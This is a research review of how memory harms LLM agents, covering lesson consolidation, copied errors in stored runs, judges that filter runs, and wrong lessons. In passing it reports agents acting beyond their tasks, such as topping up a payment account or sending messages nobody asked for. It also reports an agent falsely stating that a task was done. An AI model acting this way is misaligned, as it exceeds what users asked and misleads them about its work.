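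The third fault appears when the model's tasks vary too little. When the researchers repeatedly gave it puzzles from one family, it continued to solve those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations, because its lessons had come to describe the examples instead of the rule behind them. ACE had the same problem on ALFWorld. For tasks that involve looking at an object under a lamp, it stored instructions for a particular vase on a particular desk.

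Overgeneralizing and overfitting need opposite corrections, so telling the model to write more general or more specific lessons cannot fix both. Fixing both requires identifying which details matter, and a few runs may not contain enough information to do that.

### Which part of an update does the damage

An update to the lessons can go wrong in several ways. The model may lose information when it first summarizes a run, its earlier lessons may bias how it reads new runs, or it may damage old lessons by editing them. To separate these causes, Dylan Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and do as it updated its memory after every puzzle. They then tested the memory after 400 updates:

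| Condition | Can edit old lessons | Can delete old lessons | Can see old lessons when updating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal updating | yes | yes | yes | 43.2% |
| Add only | no | no | yes | 50.0% |
| Add and delete | no | yes | yes | 64.0% |
| Add only, old lessons hidden | no | no | no | 70.0% |
| Full record, no lessons | – | – | – | 76.6% |

The paper calls editing in place the most damaging single step and says that forbidding only this step recovers most of the 33.4-point gap between normal updating and the full record. But the add-only condition, which the paper uses to support this claim, recovers 6.8 points, or about a fifth of the gap. Hiding the old lessons as well recovers another 20.0 points.

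The add-only condition is a poor test of editing because it also forbids deletion. The fair comparison is between normal updating and the add-and-delete condition, which differ only in whether the model can edit. Their accuracies differ by 20.8 points. Editing old lessons and seeing them while writing new ones therefore appear about equally harmful. The two effects differ by 0.8 points, less than the 2 points that one puzzle is worth in a test of 50. Allowing deletion raised accuracy from 50.0% to 64.0%.

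These figures are also imprecise. Results under normal updating had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over ten runs, and the three restricted conditions have no error estimates.

A version with eight puzzles per update gives some support to the case against editing. Normal updating scored 47.8% and the add-and-delete condition scored 66.0%, so forbidding edits again helped, by 18.2 points. Hiding old lessons did not help: halfway through, the model scored 56% with them hidden and 58% with them visible. Later the hidden condition failed because the model could not see its old lessons and so could not avoid repeating them, and the memory became too long for it to read. Old lessons probably do more harm when updates are frequent, since each mistake then has more chances to influence the next lesson.

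The difference between 70.0% and 76.6% in the last step of the table may come from giving up program code rather than from generalizing. This step is meant to measure what the model loses when it first summarizes a puzzle, but the full record contained solutions as code, while the lessons were in ordinary language. When the researchers stored the full record in ordinary language too, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with hidden lessons.

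### Context length, weak models and poor prompts

One rival explanation is that agents do worse simply because a growing memory gives them more to read. Dylan Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding unrelated puzzles to the prompt. When they raised the number from 400 (about 99,000 tokens) to 3,200 (about 790,000), accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 28.2% to 24.6% for GPT-5.4. Neither drop was statistically significant. However, the test only compared long prompts with longer ones. GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% without memory in the main experiment, so if the test puzzles were the same, the first 99,000 tokens may already have lowered its accuracy by about ten points. One-pass and puzzle-by-puzzle memories were built from the same puzzles and still performed differently, which is better evidence against this explanation.

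Weak models are a more serious possibility, since GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-mini maintained many of the memories that declined. The researchers therefore ran four larger models in OpenCode, a program for coding agents, with the highest reasoning setting and broad freedom to inspect, revise and delete their own notes. They tested each on 50 puzzles:

| Model | Solved without memory | Best result along the way | Solved after 400 steps |
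|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 9 |

All four models ended below their best result, but the best of several noisy scores will usually be higher than the last one even if nothing has changed. The score of a model with a steady 50% success rate would typically vary by three or four puzzles from test to test. The drops of five and six for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 could therefore be largely chance, but the drops of eleven for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to explain that way. Sonnet 5 finished four puzzles above its score without memory, so its memory was, if anything, still helping.

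The same problem affects a comparison of seven memory systems, in which the researchers again measured the decline from the best score to the last. They report that every system declined in at least one setting, but this is weak evidence because the measure can never show an improvement. The differences between models are more informative. With ACE on AppWorld, the score fell by 50 points for GPT-5.4-mini and by 10 for Claude Sonnet 5. On WebShop, all seven systems declined less with Sonnet 5. The decline seems to be smaller with better models, which fits Zou's result with Claude Opus 5.5.

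The wording of the prompts cannot explain the difference between the one-pass and puzzle-by-puzzle memories, because both used the same instructions. The researchers also used the prompt optimizer GEPA to search for better instructions for a model whose memory had already declined, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt told the model to treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. If this test used the 19 puzzles, 66.3% is about what the model could have achieved without memory.

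However, GEPA changed only the instructions for solving puzzles, not those for writing lessons. One of the paper's prompts for writing lessons includes instructions to generalize each solution into an abstract procedure, merge similar entries and stay under a maximum number of entries. These instructions encourage the overgeneralizing that the paper describes. A prompt with instructions to keep each lesson unchanged unless new evidence contradicts it might work better, and none of these experiments rules that out.

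### Keeping the runs and making lessons optional

Dylan Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original runs as evidence and letting the agent decide when to write a lesson. They compared three arrangements on ARC-AGI Stream. Under forced consolidation, the model had to turn new puzzles into lessons at every step and could not keep the originals. Under optional consolidation, it could keep a solved puzzle, delete it or draw a lesson from it. In the third, it could only keep or delete puzzles.

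When the model could choose between storing solved puzzles and writing lessons, it quickly filled its space for solved puzzles and wrote few lessons. The abstract reports that agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate their experience into lessons. Agents that could not write lessons at all did as well as those with the choice. When the researchers hid the solved puzzles and left only the lessons, accuracy fell back to the level without memory.

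The ten-run repetition does not reproduce this advantage. After 400 steps, optional consolidation scored 49.0% and forced consolidation 43.2% when the model updated after every puzzle. Forced consolidation led 47.8% to 39.8% with eight puzzles per update, and 59.0% to 55.4% with 32. One possible reason is that the repeated runs gave the solver only the lessons, without the puzzles it had kept. The benefit seems to come from having the original puzzles available, not from the freedom to choose. The full record scored 76.6% over ten runs, far above either arrangement.

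Results on the agent benchmarks are similar but less consistent. On ALFWorld, averaged over four repetitions, GPT-5.4-mini solved 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% with a log of every past run. With lessons from ACE, AWM and Dynamic Cheatsheet, it solved 75.3%, 69.1% and 57.1%. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 68% without memory, 66% with all the logs and 74% with ACE. The paper marks a lesson-writing system as beaten if any of six versions of the logs outscored it, which favors the logs.

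These logs already contained some interpretation, so they were not strictly raw-episode memories. A model had written a prose summary of each AppWorld run and, for each ALFWorld run, a description, a cleaned-up account of the actions and a set of strategic guidelines. But each entry covered only one run and was not rewritten afterward. The benchmark results are therefore evidence against merging and rewriting lessons across runs, but they provide little evidence about whether agents should draw lessons at all.

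Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's system goes further by discarding its rules after each task. A less drastic option is to consolidate less often. Under forced consolidation, updating after every 32 puzzles instead of after each one raised final accuracy from 43.2% to 59.0%, closing almost half the gap to the full record. With larger batches, the model sees more examples of each puzzle family at once and has fewer chances to damage what it has already written.

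### When lessons transfer better than trajectories

Keeping every trajectory works best when new tasks resemble old ones. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) tested what happens when the tasks change. Their agent, running on the model Qwen-Plus, practised 200 tasks of one kind and then 200 of another, keeping its memory throughout. One version stored full trajectories. In the other, the model drew roughly three lessons from each run and stored those instead. Before each new task, the agent retrieved the memory of one earlier run.

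On ALFWorld, the agent first learned to put an object somewhere and then to clean an object before putting it somewhere. The other environment was BabyAI, a simple grid world with written instructions, where it first learned to reach objects, pick them up and open doors, and then to find a named object. The table shows success on the second kind of task, which was harder in both environments:

| | No memory | Trajectories, second task only | Trajectories, both tasks | Lessons, second task only | Lessons, both tasks |
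|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 54% | 80.5% | 71.0% | 65.5% | 72.0% |
| BabyAI | 49% | 53.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 55.0% |

Earlier practice on a different task lowered the agent's scores by 9.5 and 7.5 points when it stored trajectories, and raised them by 6.5 and 9.0 points when it stored lessons. For example, when the agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge, it retrieved a trajectory in which it had moved a bowl without cleaning it. It reasoned that a bowl from the dining table was probably clean, put it straight in the fridge and failed. With lessons in memory, the agent washed the bowl first. On ALFWorld, almost all the harm from old trajectories came on tasks that the agent could not solve without memory, where it depended most on what it retrieved.

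*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found the same pattern in coding agents. When an agent retrieved a trajectory from a different kind of project, it sometimes copied commands that did not work in the current project, while general advice from the same source helped. In both studies, a trajectory's specific details helped agents with similar tasks but misled them on different ones.

The advantage of lessons is smaller than the changes of +6.5 and −9.5 suggest, because each change starts from a different baseline. After both rounds of practice on ALFWorld, the two kinds of memory were practically tied, at 72.0% and 71.0%. On BabyAI, lessons led by 9 points, but with 100 test tasks and two runs per condition, much of that lead could be due to chance. When the harder kind of task came first, the two kinds of memory transferred about equally well. The best ALFWorld result in the table comes from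 trajectories of the same kind of task.

These findings are compatible with the decline that Dylan Zhang and colleagues measured, because Hu and colleagues had the model write lessons once for each run and never revise them. A lesson can transfer well when it is new and still deteriorate if a model keeps rewriting it. However, Hu and colleagues' results do weaken the general case for storing only what happened. They also show that memories of putting an object away can interfere with tasks that require cleaning it first, even when those memories keep every detail of the original run. Missing conditions in the lessons are therefore not the only cause of that interference.

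### How this differs from catastrophic forgetting

The decline resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network gets worse at old tasks as it trains on new ones, because the new training changes weights that the old tasks relied on. The position paper *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* argues that this problem has persisted because researchers have concentrated on putting new knowledge into a model's weights. An agent with a memory store avoids this form of the problem because its weights do not change.

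Dylan Zhang and colleagues give four reasons for treating the decline of lessons as a separate problem from forgetting in neural networks. The decline occurs even when the model goes over the same puzzles, without any new kind of task. Mixing task types within an update makes the decline worse, whereas mixing old and new examples normally protects a network from forgetting. The same runs produce a worse memory when they arrive in small batches than when they arrive all at once. The memory also acquires rules that were never true, as well as losing some true ones.

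The argument from small batches is weak, because a neural network also forgets when it trains on tasks one after another but not when it trains on them together. The effect of mixing and the invention of false rules are better grounds for the distinction. The practical difference is also smaller than the paper suggests. A standard remedy for catastrophic forgetting is to rehearse old examples during new training, and keeping the original runs for the model to consult serves much the same purpose.

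An agent can also lose access to an old lesson that is still in its store. Hu and colleagues saw this on BabyAI when they stored each lesson as a separate entry and retrieved three at a time. After the agent practised finding objects, its store was full of nearly identical advice about searching rooms, and it retrieved this advice instead of the older lessons. Success on the first kind of task fell by 10 points, although the lessons for that task were still stored unchanged. Bundling the lessons from each run into one entry prevented the loss.

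## How stored mistakes are copied into later tasks

A memory that keeps the original runs avoids the damage done by rewriting, but it also keeps every mistake in those runs. In error propagation, the agent retrieves a faulty run as an example and imitates it, so the mistake affects a new task. If the new run is then stored, the agent can copy either faulty run in later tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou distinguish error propagation from error reproduction, in which a mistake returns through a newly written lesson.

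Most of the evidence comes from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies raw-episode memories, in which each record pairs a task with what the agent did.

### How closely agents follow their records

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing code, using four earlier runs as examples. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next three seconds, using one earlier run. The CIC-IoT agent identifies the type of attack from measurements of network traffic, using three earlier runs. Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored records and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

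For every task, the researchers measured input similarity, which is how closely the new task resembles the one in the record, and output similarity, which is how closely the agent's answer resembles the recorded answer. For EHRAgent, input similarity compares embeddings of the two questions, and output similarity is a score from a program that detects plagiarized code. For AgentDriver, output similarity is

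exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two paths written as lists of coordinates. Identical paths score 1, and the score drops quickly towards 0 as the paths move apart.

Input and output similarity rose together in all three agents, and AgentDriver showed the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, meaning that an agent tends to produce output like that of a stored run when the two tasks are similar. They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient, and their main plots exaggerate it because they show running averages over the whole sequence of tasks. As the store grows, the agent finds closer matches, so average input similarity rises and will correlate with anything else that rises over time. Similar tasks also tend to have similar correct answers. For example, two cars on an empty, straight road should follow nearly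 the same path even if neither planner had access to the other's output.

The paper's appendix describes v₂ as the correct path, which would mean the AgentDriver score measures accuracy rather than copying. That description is probably a mistake, because agents that added their own runs to the store scored higher than an agent with a fixed store, even when they drove worse.

### Replacing the agent's runs with correct ones

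Xiong and colleagues also ran a better test of copying, in which they changed only the content of the examples. AgentDriver retrieved the same records for the same tasks, but they replaced the paths it had stored with the correct ones from the driving dataset. Any difference in success must then come from errors in the agent's own paths.

A gap appeared immediately, and it widened over time both when the agent stored every run and when a weak judge chose which runs to store. In a separate test, the researchers added random noise to the paths in the starting memory and let the agent store nothing new. The agent's success rate dropped quickly within 500 tasks. With no feedback loop, this test shows directly that bad examples lead to bad output.

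The widening gap is weaker evidence that mistakes compound. AgentDriver's store begins with 180 correct paths, which the agent's own runs gradually outnumber, so the share of faulty examples would rise for a while even if the agent's error rate stayed constant. The paper also plots the gaps as curves without giving their numerical size.

When AgentDriver stored only paths close to the correct ones, it started behind the error-free version but caught up, and after about 2,000 tasks it was slightly ahead. A seminar presentation on the revised version of the paper (Ida, 2026, *最先端NLP勉強会2026*) suggests that this is because the reference paths come from human drivers and are not always the best ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the benchmark scores the agent by its distance from those same human paths. The agent's own paths may also be easier for the model to imitate. The revised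 version adds an artificial agent, RegAgent, which predicts the output of a hidden linear formula. Its tasks have exact answers, and the agent's own runs never beat the correct ones.

### Storing every run or only approved ones

An obvious remedy is to check each run before storing it. The revised version compares three automatic judges with a strict one, which checks the agent's output against the correct answer and stands in for a careful human. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully, as Ida reports it:

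| What the agent added to its store | RegAgent | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.5 | 16.8 | 40.1 | 71.5 |
| Every run | 55.5 | 13.1 | 32.3 | 59.9 |
| Runs approved by GPT-4o-mini | 63.2 | 26.2 | 36.9 | 74.0 |
| Runs approved by GPT-4.1-mini | 65.8 | 32.2 | 40.0 | 68.8 |
| Runs approved by a specially trained GPT-4.1-mini | 67.4 | 34.7 | 47.4 | 79.5 |
| Runs approved by the strict judge | 71.0 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 85.4 |

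(For RegAgent, the three automatic judges are error limits of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, where an answer counts as correct if its error is at most 1.)

All four agents did worse, by 4 to 12 points, when they stored every run than when they stored nothing new. They all did best with the strict judge. The three automatic judges were less dependable. On AgentDriver, the two untrained ones did no better than storing nothing new, and on RegAgent none of the three did. The trained judge did better than the untrained ones, but it needed 300 labelled runs for each kind of task.

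The CIC-IoT results are the least settled, because the strict judge's lead over the fixed store was 3 points in the 2025 version and 14 in the revised one.

A weak judge can let most failed runs into an agent's memory. In the 2025 version, EHRAgent's weak judge was the model's own signal that it had finished the task. The agent solved 31.4% of 2,392 tasks, or about 750, but added 1,781 runs to its store. At least 1,030 of the stored runs were therefore wrong, so the judge let through at least 63% of the failed runs. Even so, accuracy was far above the 13.0% that the agent reached when it stored every run. The rejected runs were ones the model had not managed to finish, and these were probably the most harmful examples.

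On AgentDriver, the judge and the benchmark use different criteria for a good run. The judge is instructed to accept any path that heads roughly towards the goal, stays on drivable ground and avoids collisions. The benchmark counts a path as a success only if it stays close to the one the human driver took. Some of the "mistakes" in the store may therefore be safe driving, and the harm from them is a drop in similarity to a human driver.

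### An illustration of the feedback loop

A small calculation shows why even an imperfect filter can help a great deal. The numbers are made up. Suppose that an agent sees one record, drawn at random from its store, before each task. It errs 80% of the time after a faulty record and 10% of the time after a sound one. If f is the share of faulty records in the store, its error rate is

e = 0.8f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.7f

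If the agent stores every run, the share of faulty records drifts towards the rate at which the agent produces them. In the long run f equals e, so

e = 0.1 + 0.7e, which gives e = 0.1/0.3 ≈ 33%

With only sound records, the agent would err 10% of the time. If it copied only those original mistakes, the rate would rise to 17%. Copies of copies add another 16 points, bringing the rate to 33%. The result depends heavily on how closely the agent follows faulty records. If it errs 90% of the time after seeing one, instead of 80%, the error rate settles at 50%.

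Now add a filter that keeps every sound run but lets through only a quarter of the faulty ones. The share of faulty records becomes

f = 0.25e / (0.25e + 1 − e)

Putting this into the first equation gives 0.75e² − 0.9e + 0.1 = 0. The only solution below 1 is e ≈ 0.124, so the error rate settles near 12%. The filter stops three quarters of the faulty runs but removes about nine tenths of the added errors, because each faulty run it stops would have been copied in later tasks. A filter that lets through 63% of faulty runs, the minimum for EHRAgent's weak judge, would bring the rate down to 19%. A judge that rejects half of all runs at random would not lower the rate, because the store would keep the same proportion of faulty records.

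The decline can also be slow. An agent that starts with 100 sound records and stores every run has an error rate of about 22% when the store reaches 1,000 records and 27% when it reaches 10,000. A test with one or two thousand tasks could therefore end long before the error rate stops rising.

The calculation leaves out the main benefit of memory, which is that a larger store of sound records contains closer matches to new tasks. In the calculation, the agent's error rate can never fall below 10%, whereas the real AgentDriver gained 11 points over its fixed store by adding good runs. The calculation also treats all tasks as equally hard and all records as equally likely to be retrieved. Real agents retrieve records from similar tasks, often several at once. In a group of hard tasks, most runs fail and then become examples for later runs, so errors may accumulate there while the overall average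 barely changes. Hard tasks also produce both faulty records and later failures, so an agent that errs 80% of the time after a faulty record isn't necessarily copying the record's mistake each time.

### Correct runs that make poor examples

Some records pass the strict judge and still don't help. Xiong and colleagues found records whose tasks closely resembled the new ones but whose outputs the agent did not reproduce, which they call misaligned experience replay. In 2025 they explained that such records offer little guidance, so the agent has to rely on its own reasoning. In their 2026 revision, they describe them as runs that seem correct but can be of limited value or even misleading.

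A successful run can still cause later errors in at least two ways. EHRAgent's strict judge checks only whether the right answer appears in the output. Suppose a question asks how many patients on a ward received a drug, and all of them did. Code that counts every patient on the ward gives the right number and is stored as a success, but it gives wrong answers for wards where some patients did not receive the drug. A run can also be right for its own task but wrong for a similar one. In Hu and colleagues' test, the agent followed a record of moving a bowl and put a bowl away unwashed when the new task also required washing it.

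A judge that looks at one run in isolation will often miss both problems, but they show up when the agent uses the record. Xiong and colleagues therefore score each record by the results of the later tasks that retrieved it. With the strict judge, EHRAgent deletes a record once it has served as an example more than five times, if the average success on those tasks is 70% or less. A second rule deletes records that the agent has rarely or never retrieved over the last few hundred tasks. The table shows success rates in the revised version when the strict judge controlled what entered the store:

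| Records deleted | RegAgent | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 38.7 | 51.0 | 85.4 |
| Rarely retrieved | 67.7 | 38.6 | 50.9 | 80.8 |
| Poor results in later tasks | 69.8 | 42.1 | 51.8 | 89.6 |
| Either | 66.6 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 85.5 |

Deleting records with poor later results raised success by 3.4 points on EHRAgent and 4.2 on CIC-IoT. The 0.8-point gain on AgentDriver is only 16 tasks out of 2,000 and could be due to chance. On RegAgent, every form of deletion hurt performance, probably because the strict judge had already kept the records accurate, so deletion mainly removed close matches.

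The combined rule is more useful for saving space. In the 2025 version, it cut EHRAgent's store from 1,012 records to 248 while accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.9%. (The formula printed in that version deletes a record only if it meets both conditions. The combined rule leaves the smallest store of all, so it must delete records that meet either one, and Ida's slides describe it that way.)

The deleted EHRAgent records had about the same input similarity as the kept ones but much lower output similarity. This is consistent with their being poor examples, but the rule could also delete a good record whose neighbouring tasks are hard. EHRAgent is also given four records at a time, so when one misleads the agent, the error counts against the sound ones too.

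The rule of deleting memories by their later results also requires a reliable measure of success. When the weak judge decided both what to store and what to delete, the rule lowered success from 37.0% to 34.0% on AgentDriver and from 60.7% to 53.1% on CIC-IoT. Agents in real use usually have no strict judge, so their results may be closer to these.

### Robots that replay stored positions

All of these agents store whole runs and receive them as examples. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) found copying in an agent that writes notes instead. They had GPT-6 Astra directly control a simulated two-armed robot by choosing the position of each hand. The model practiced each task up to 15 times and rewrote its notes on the task after each attempt. The notes then stayed fixed during testing. Across 26 tasks, they raised the success rate from 46.7% to 81.7%.

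The agent still failed 93 of the 510 test runs. In 41 of those failures it replayed stored coordinates, meaning that at least a quarter of its arm movements ended within a centimetre of a position in its notes. But the agent also succeeded by replaying coordinates. Of the 41 failures, 27 came from seven tasks in which the objects always start in the same places, so replay is sensible. In successful runs on those tasks, the agent replayed a median of 76% of its movements, whereas only 3% of an agent's movements matched the same positions when it had no notes. The 41 failures are therefore not a count of errors caused by copying.

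A nut-tightening task shows how replay can go wrong. The agent succeeded in 14 of 20 runs with its notes, compared with 2 without them. In all 20 runs with notes, more than half of its movements ended near stored positions. The notes contained positions from both successful and stalled attempts, and these were only a few millimetres apart. In one failed run, the agent repeatedly placed the nut near these positions until it ran out of steps.

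Yao and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They stated in the instructions for writing notes that coordinates from one scene are not commands for another, and they told the model in the test prompt to treat the notes as hypotheses. The notes on the nut even include a remark that fixed positions are unreliable. The agent still relied on fixed positions in this task, despite these warnings.

Placing pens in a holder went wrong for a different reason. The agent succeeded in 7 of its 15 practice attempts, but in four of those the simulator reported success only while the agent was making a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be in the holder. The adjustment may have completed the task, or the pen may have settled by itself. The model wrote that such a step "can precede success without proving its exact mechanism", but still recommended it. In testing, the agent succeeded in only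 5 of 20 runs. It was not copying coordinates, since hardly any of its movements in the 15 failures matched stored positions.

The doubtful recipe may have caused some of the agent's failures, but the results don't establish that. Without notes, the agent succeeded in 3 of 20 runs, so the notes as a whole did no visible harm. In one failed run with notes, the agent did not follow their advice on how to check the pens and wrongly reported that all three were in the holder. A better recipe would not necessarily have prevented this error.

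### False claims that survive rewriting

A mistake can also persist when the memory is a short summary that the model rewrites after every action, because the model can copy a false claim from the old summary into the new one. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-consistency bias. The copying makes successive summaries agree, which can be mistaken for a sign of accuracy.

In one run of an agent based on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and said a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The latest observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The model corrected the location in its next summary but kept the false claim about the pot.

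The false claim survived several more rewrites, although the observations repeatedly showed an empty pot. It then became vague and disappeared, but the model never wrote that the pot was empty. The model corrected the location, but it later became wrong again. So a correction may not last, and a false claim can disappear without being corrected.

The researchers chose this one run after seeing the results, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often. It also covers only one task. A false claim in a store that lasts between tasks could do damage for longer, but the agent would rarely see evidence against it as direct as an empty pot.

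Choi and colleagues also tried four additions to the model's training. One penalized the model for reacting too strongly to changes in the old summary, which should limit the effect of errors carried over from it. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, this raised the average score from 45.2 to 48.6. Training the model to predict rewards from its internal state raised the score slightly more, to 49.0. The researchers did not count false claims in the trained models' summaries, so they cannot say whether either method reduced them. A model that relies less on its old summary may also lose accurate information.

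## Wrong lessons, and why deleting them may not remove them

A stored run can mislead an agent, but it at least records what happened. A lesson also includes an explanation of why it happened, and the model that writes the lesson often has little evidence for that explanation. A run in ALFWorld can contain dozens of actions but has only a single label, success or failure, so the model has to guess which actions mattered and when they would work again.

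### A lamp rule that its own source contradicts

Lee and colleagues describe a wrong rule that ExpeL wrote after reading several successful runs in ALFWorld. Some ALFWorld tasks ask the agent to look at an object under a desk lamp, which requires holding the object while the lamp is on. Under ExpeL's rule, the task ends once the lamp is on and the object is beside it, whether on the desk or in the agent's hand. An agent with this rule found a vase on the desk, turned on the lamp and declared the task finished. It failed, although it had solved the same task in all three runs without memory.

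One of the source runs shows that the rule is wrong. The lamp was on from the fourth turn with a pencil beside it, but the episode continued until the agent picked up the pencil on the eighth. ExpeL added the part about the desk while revising its rules from a batch that included this run. The run had succeeded, so a check for success would not have caught the mistake.

A model can also go wrong because it lacks a fact about the environment. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AWM and ReasoningBank on web-browsing tasks and gave the lesson writer the true outcome of each run. But ReasoningBank kept recommending APIs (interfaces for programs) to an agent that could only use a browser. The instructions for writing lessons didn't mention this limit. When the tasks came in random order, both systems often did worse than the agent without memory.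 Adding grading criteria, feedback from the environment and a clearer description of it closed 31% of that gap, so most of the loss has some other cause.

### Lessons from bad luck

Sometimes an agent fails even though it did nothing wrong. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) created 256 simulated routine jobs, such as sending invoices, each with a choice of two tools. In the log, one tool had worked in 80% to 93% of its last few hundred runs and the other in 50% to 70%. In the previous run, the agent had chosen the better tool, which had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run using ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model then read the log, a report of the failure and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

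Across 11 models, the model chose the worse tool in the new session 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The model could already see all of the lesson's evidence in the log. In three examples that Nakayashiki examined, the lesson advised switching tools after an error during a run, but the model applied this advice to its first choice in the next run.

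Some of these choices were defensible, because half of the logs didn't state that failures were independent, so a recent failure could have meant that the tool was broken. The lesson raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points with those logs and by about 4 with the logs that did state it. Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Lucky successes did almost no harm. After the worse tool happened to work, the models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% without it.

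ReasoningBank uses different instructions for successes and failures, and the one for failures calls for recovery procedures even if there is nothing to correct. Nakayashiki replaced both with a single instruction that let the model answer that nothing needed to change, and the rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. The lesson may have acted partly as a second reminder of the failure. No test ruled this out by repeating the news of the failure without advice. After a report that the better tool had just succeeded, the same lesson led to the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

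### What went wrong in 355 failures

The 355 failures that Lee and colleagues examined, all on tasks the agent had solved in every run without memory, came from five memory systems including their own. A second model assigned a cause to each:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | The lamp rule |
| The lesson was sound but did not cover this task | 41 | A lesson about answering questions by text led the agent to send a message nobody had asked for |
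| The lesson was sound and relevant, but the agent misused it | 45 | A lesson said that a shop allows one change to the items in an order, and the agent concluded that it could change the address repeatedly |
| The agent followed a sound lesson but missed a better one | 28 | The agent read only the first page of its contacts, although another lesson said to read every page |
| No link to memory | 171 | The agent topped up a payment account without being asked |

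Memory played a part in 184 of the 355 failures, or 52%. Wrong lessons were the most common cause among these, with 70 cases, but in the other 114 the agent followed a sound lesson. Deleting every wrong lesson would therefore have prevented at most 70 failures.

Other researchers have also seen agents misuse good advice. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports that agents rely on raw trajectories but often overlook or misread condensed lessons. In the coding tasks of *Memory Transfer Learning*, lessons about checking one's work sometimes gave agents false confidence. The agents ran a superficial check, took it as proof that their work was correct, and missed part of the specification.

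The risk of wrong lessons seems to depend on the type of lesson stored. Wrong lessons caused 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only 2 of AWM's 68. Both systems learned only from successful runs in this test, so learning from failed runs cannot explain the difference. AWM's workflows mostly repeat steps that worked, whereas ExpeL's rules also include claims about how the environment behaves, such as when a task counts as finished. AWM's failures came more often from workflows that the agent misused or applied to the wrong task.

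These counts are approximate. The judging model assigned only one cause to each failure, and it checked whether the lesson was wrong before checking whether the agent had also misused it. It attributed a failure to memory if the agent's reasoning mentioned a lesson or its actions followed one. An agent can mention a lesson that had no effect on its actions, or follow one without mentioning it.

### Linking each lesson to its source

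The run behind the lamp rule contained the evidence against it, but the agent that followed the rule could not see that run. Lee and colleagues' own system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the full trajectory of the run it came from and to a short analysis of why that run succeeded or failed. A model writes the analysis and up to three lessons for each past run, and each lesson states when it applies. The model writes lessons for each run separately and never merges or revises them, so every lesson has one identifiable source.

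The agent starts each new task by reading all the lessons. It is instructed to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks a detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and to check the sources again whenever an action fails. In one crafting task, two lessons conflicted over whether a procedure worked. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links to their sources followed the wrong lesson and failed.

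WikiTrace averaged 90.2 over eight sets of test tasks, compared with 87.0 for the same lessons without links and 79.5 for no memory. Regression was 4.5% with WikiTrace and 6.5% with the unlinked lessons, both below the 9.7% that occurs by chance when the agent reruns without memory. So even with the unlinked lessons, the agent was less likely to fail these tasks than with no memory. Regression with ExpeL, AWM and ReasoningBank was closer to the chance level.

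The drop from 6.5% to 4.5% could mean that the agent followed fewer bad lessons or that it became more reliable in general. The 355 judged failures suggest some of both. Of these, 62 occurred with lessons alone and 46 with WikiTrace. Failures from wrong or out-of-scope lessons fell from 26 to 13, which is the effect the links should have. Failures unrelated to memory also fell, from 24 to 18, while failures from misused lessons rose from 2 to 6.

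Lee and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the source runs, but the WikiTrace agent was also the only one whose instructions treated lessons as something to check. In the three simulated text worlds, it opened a source in 430 of about 1,600 runs. In the rest, it still scored higher than the agent with lessons alone, and it reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the instructions.

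The sources themselves seem most useful when the agent is stuck. WikiTrace's lead was 17.3 points when the agent looked for a specific fact after a blocked attempt, and 3.4 points when the agent opened a run as a routine precaution. The agent decided when to look, so the two groups of cases may differ in other ways. With a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, WikiTrace's overall lead over unlinked lessons was only 1.8 points. The links made each task about 17% more expensive.

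### How a deleted lesson can come back

WikiTrace's memory is read-only during testing, so an agent that discovers a wrong lesson leaves it in place for the next task. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou argue that deleting the lesson may not be enough, because it has already influenced the agent's runs.

As an example of error reproduction, suppose that a model writes a rule to inspect the microwave before heating food. The inspection is useless but takes only one action, so an agent that follows the rule still usually succeeds. After twenty heating tasks, the store contains twenty runs that include the inspection, most of them successful. Someone then deletes the rule, but the next time the model looks for what successful heating runs have in common, it finds the inspection and writes the rule again.

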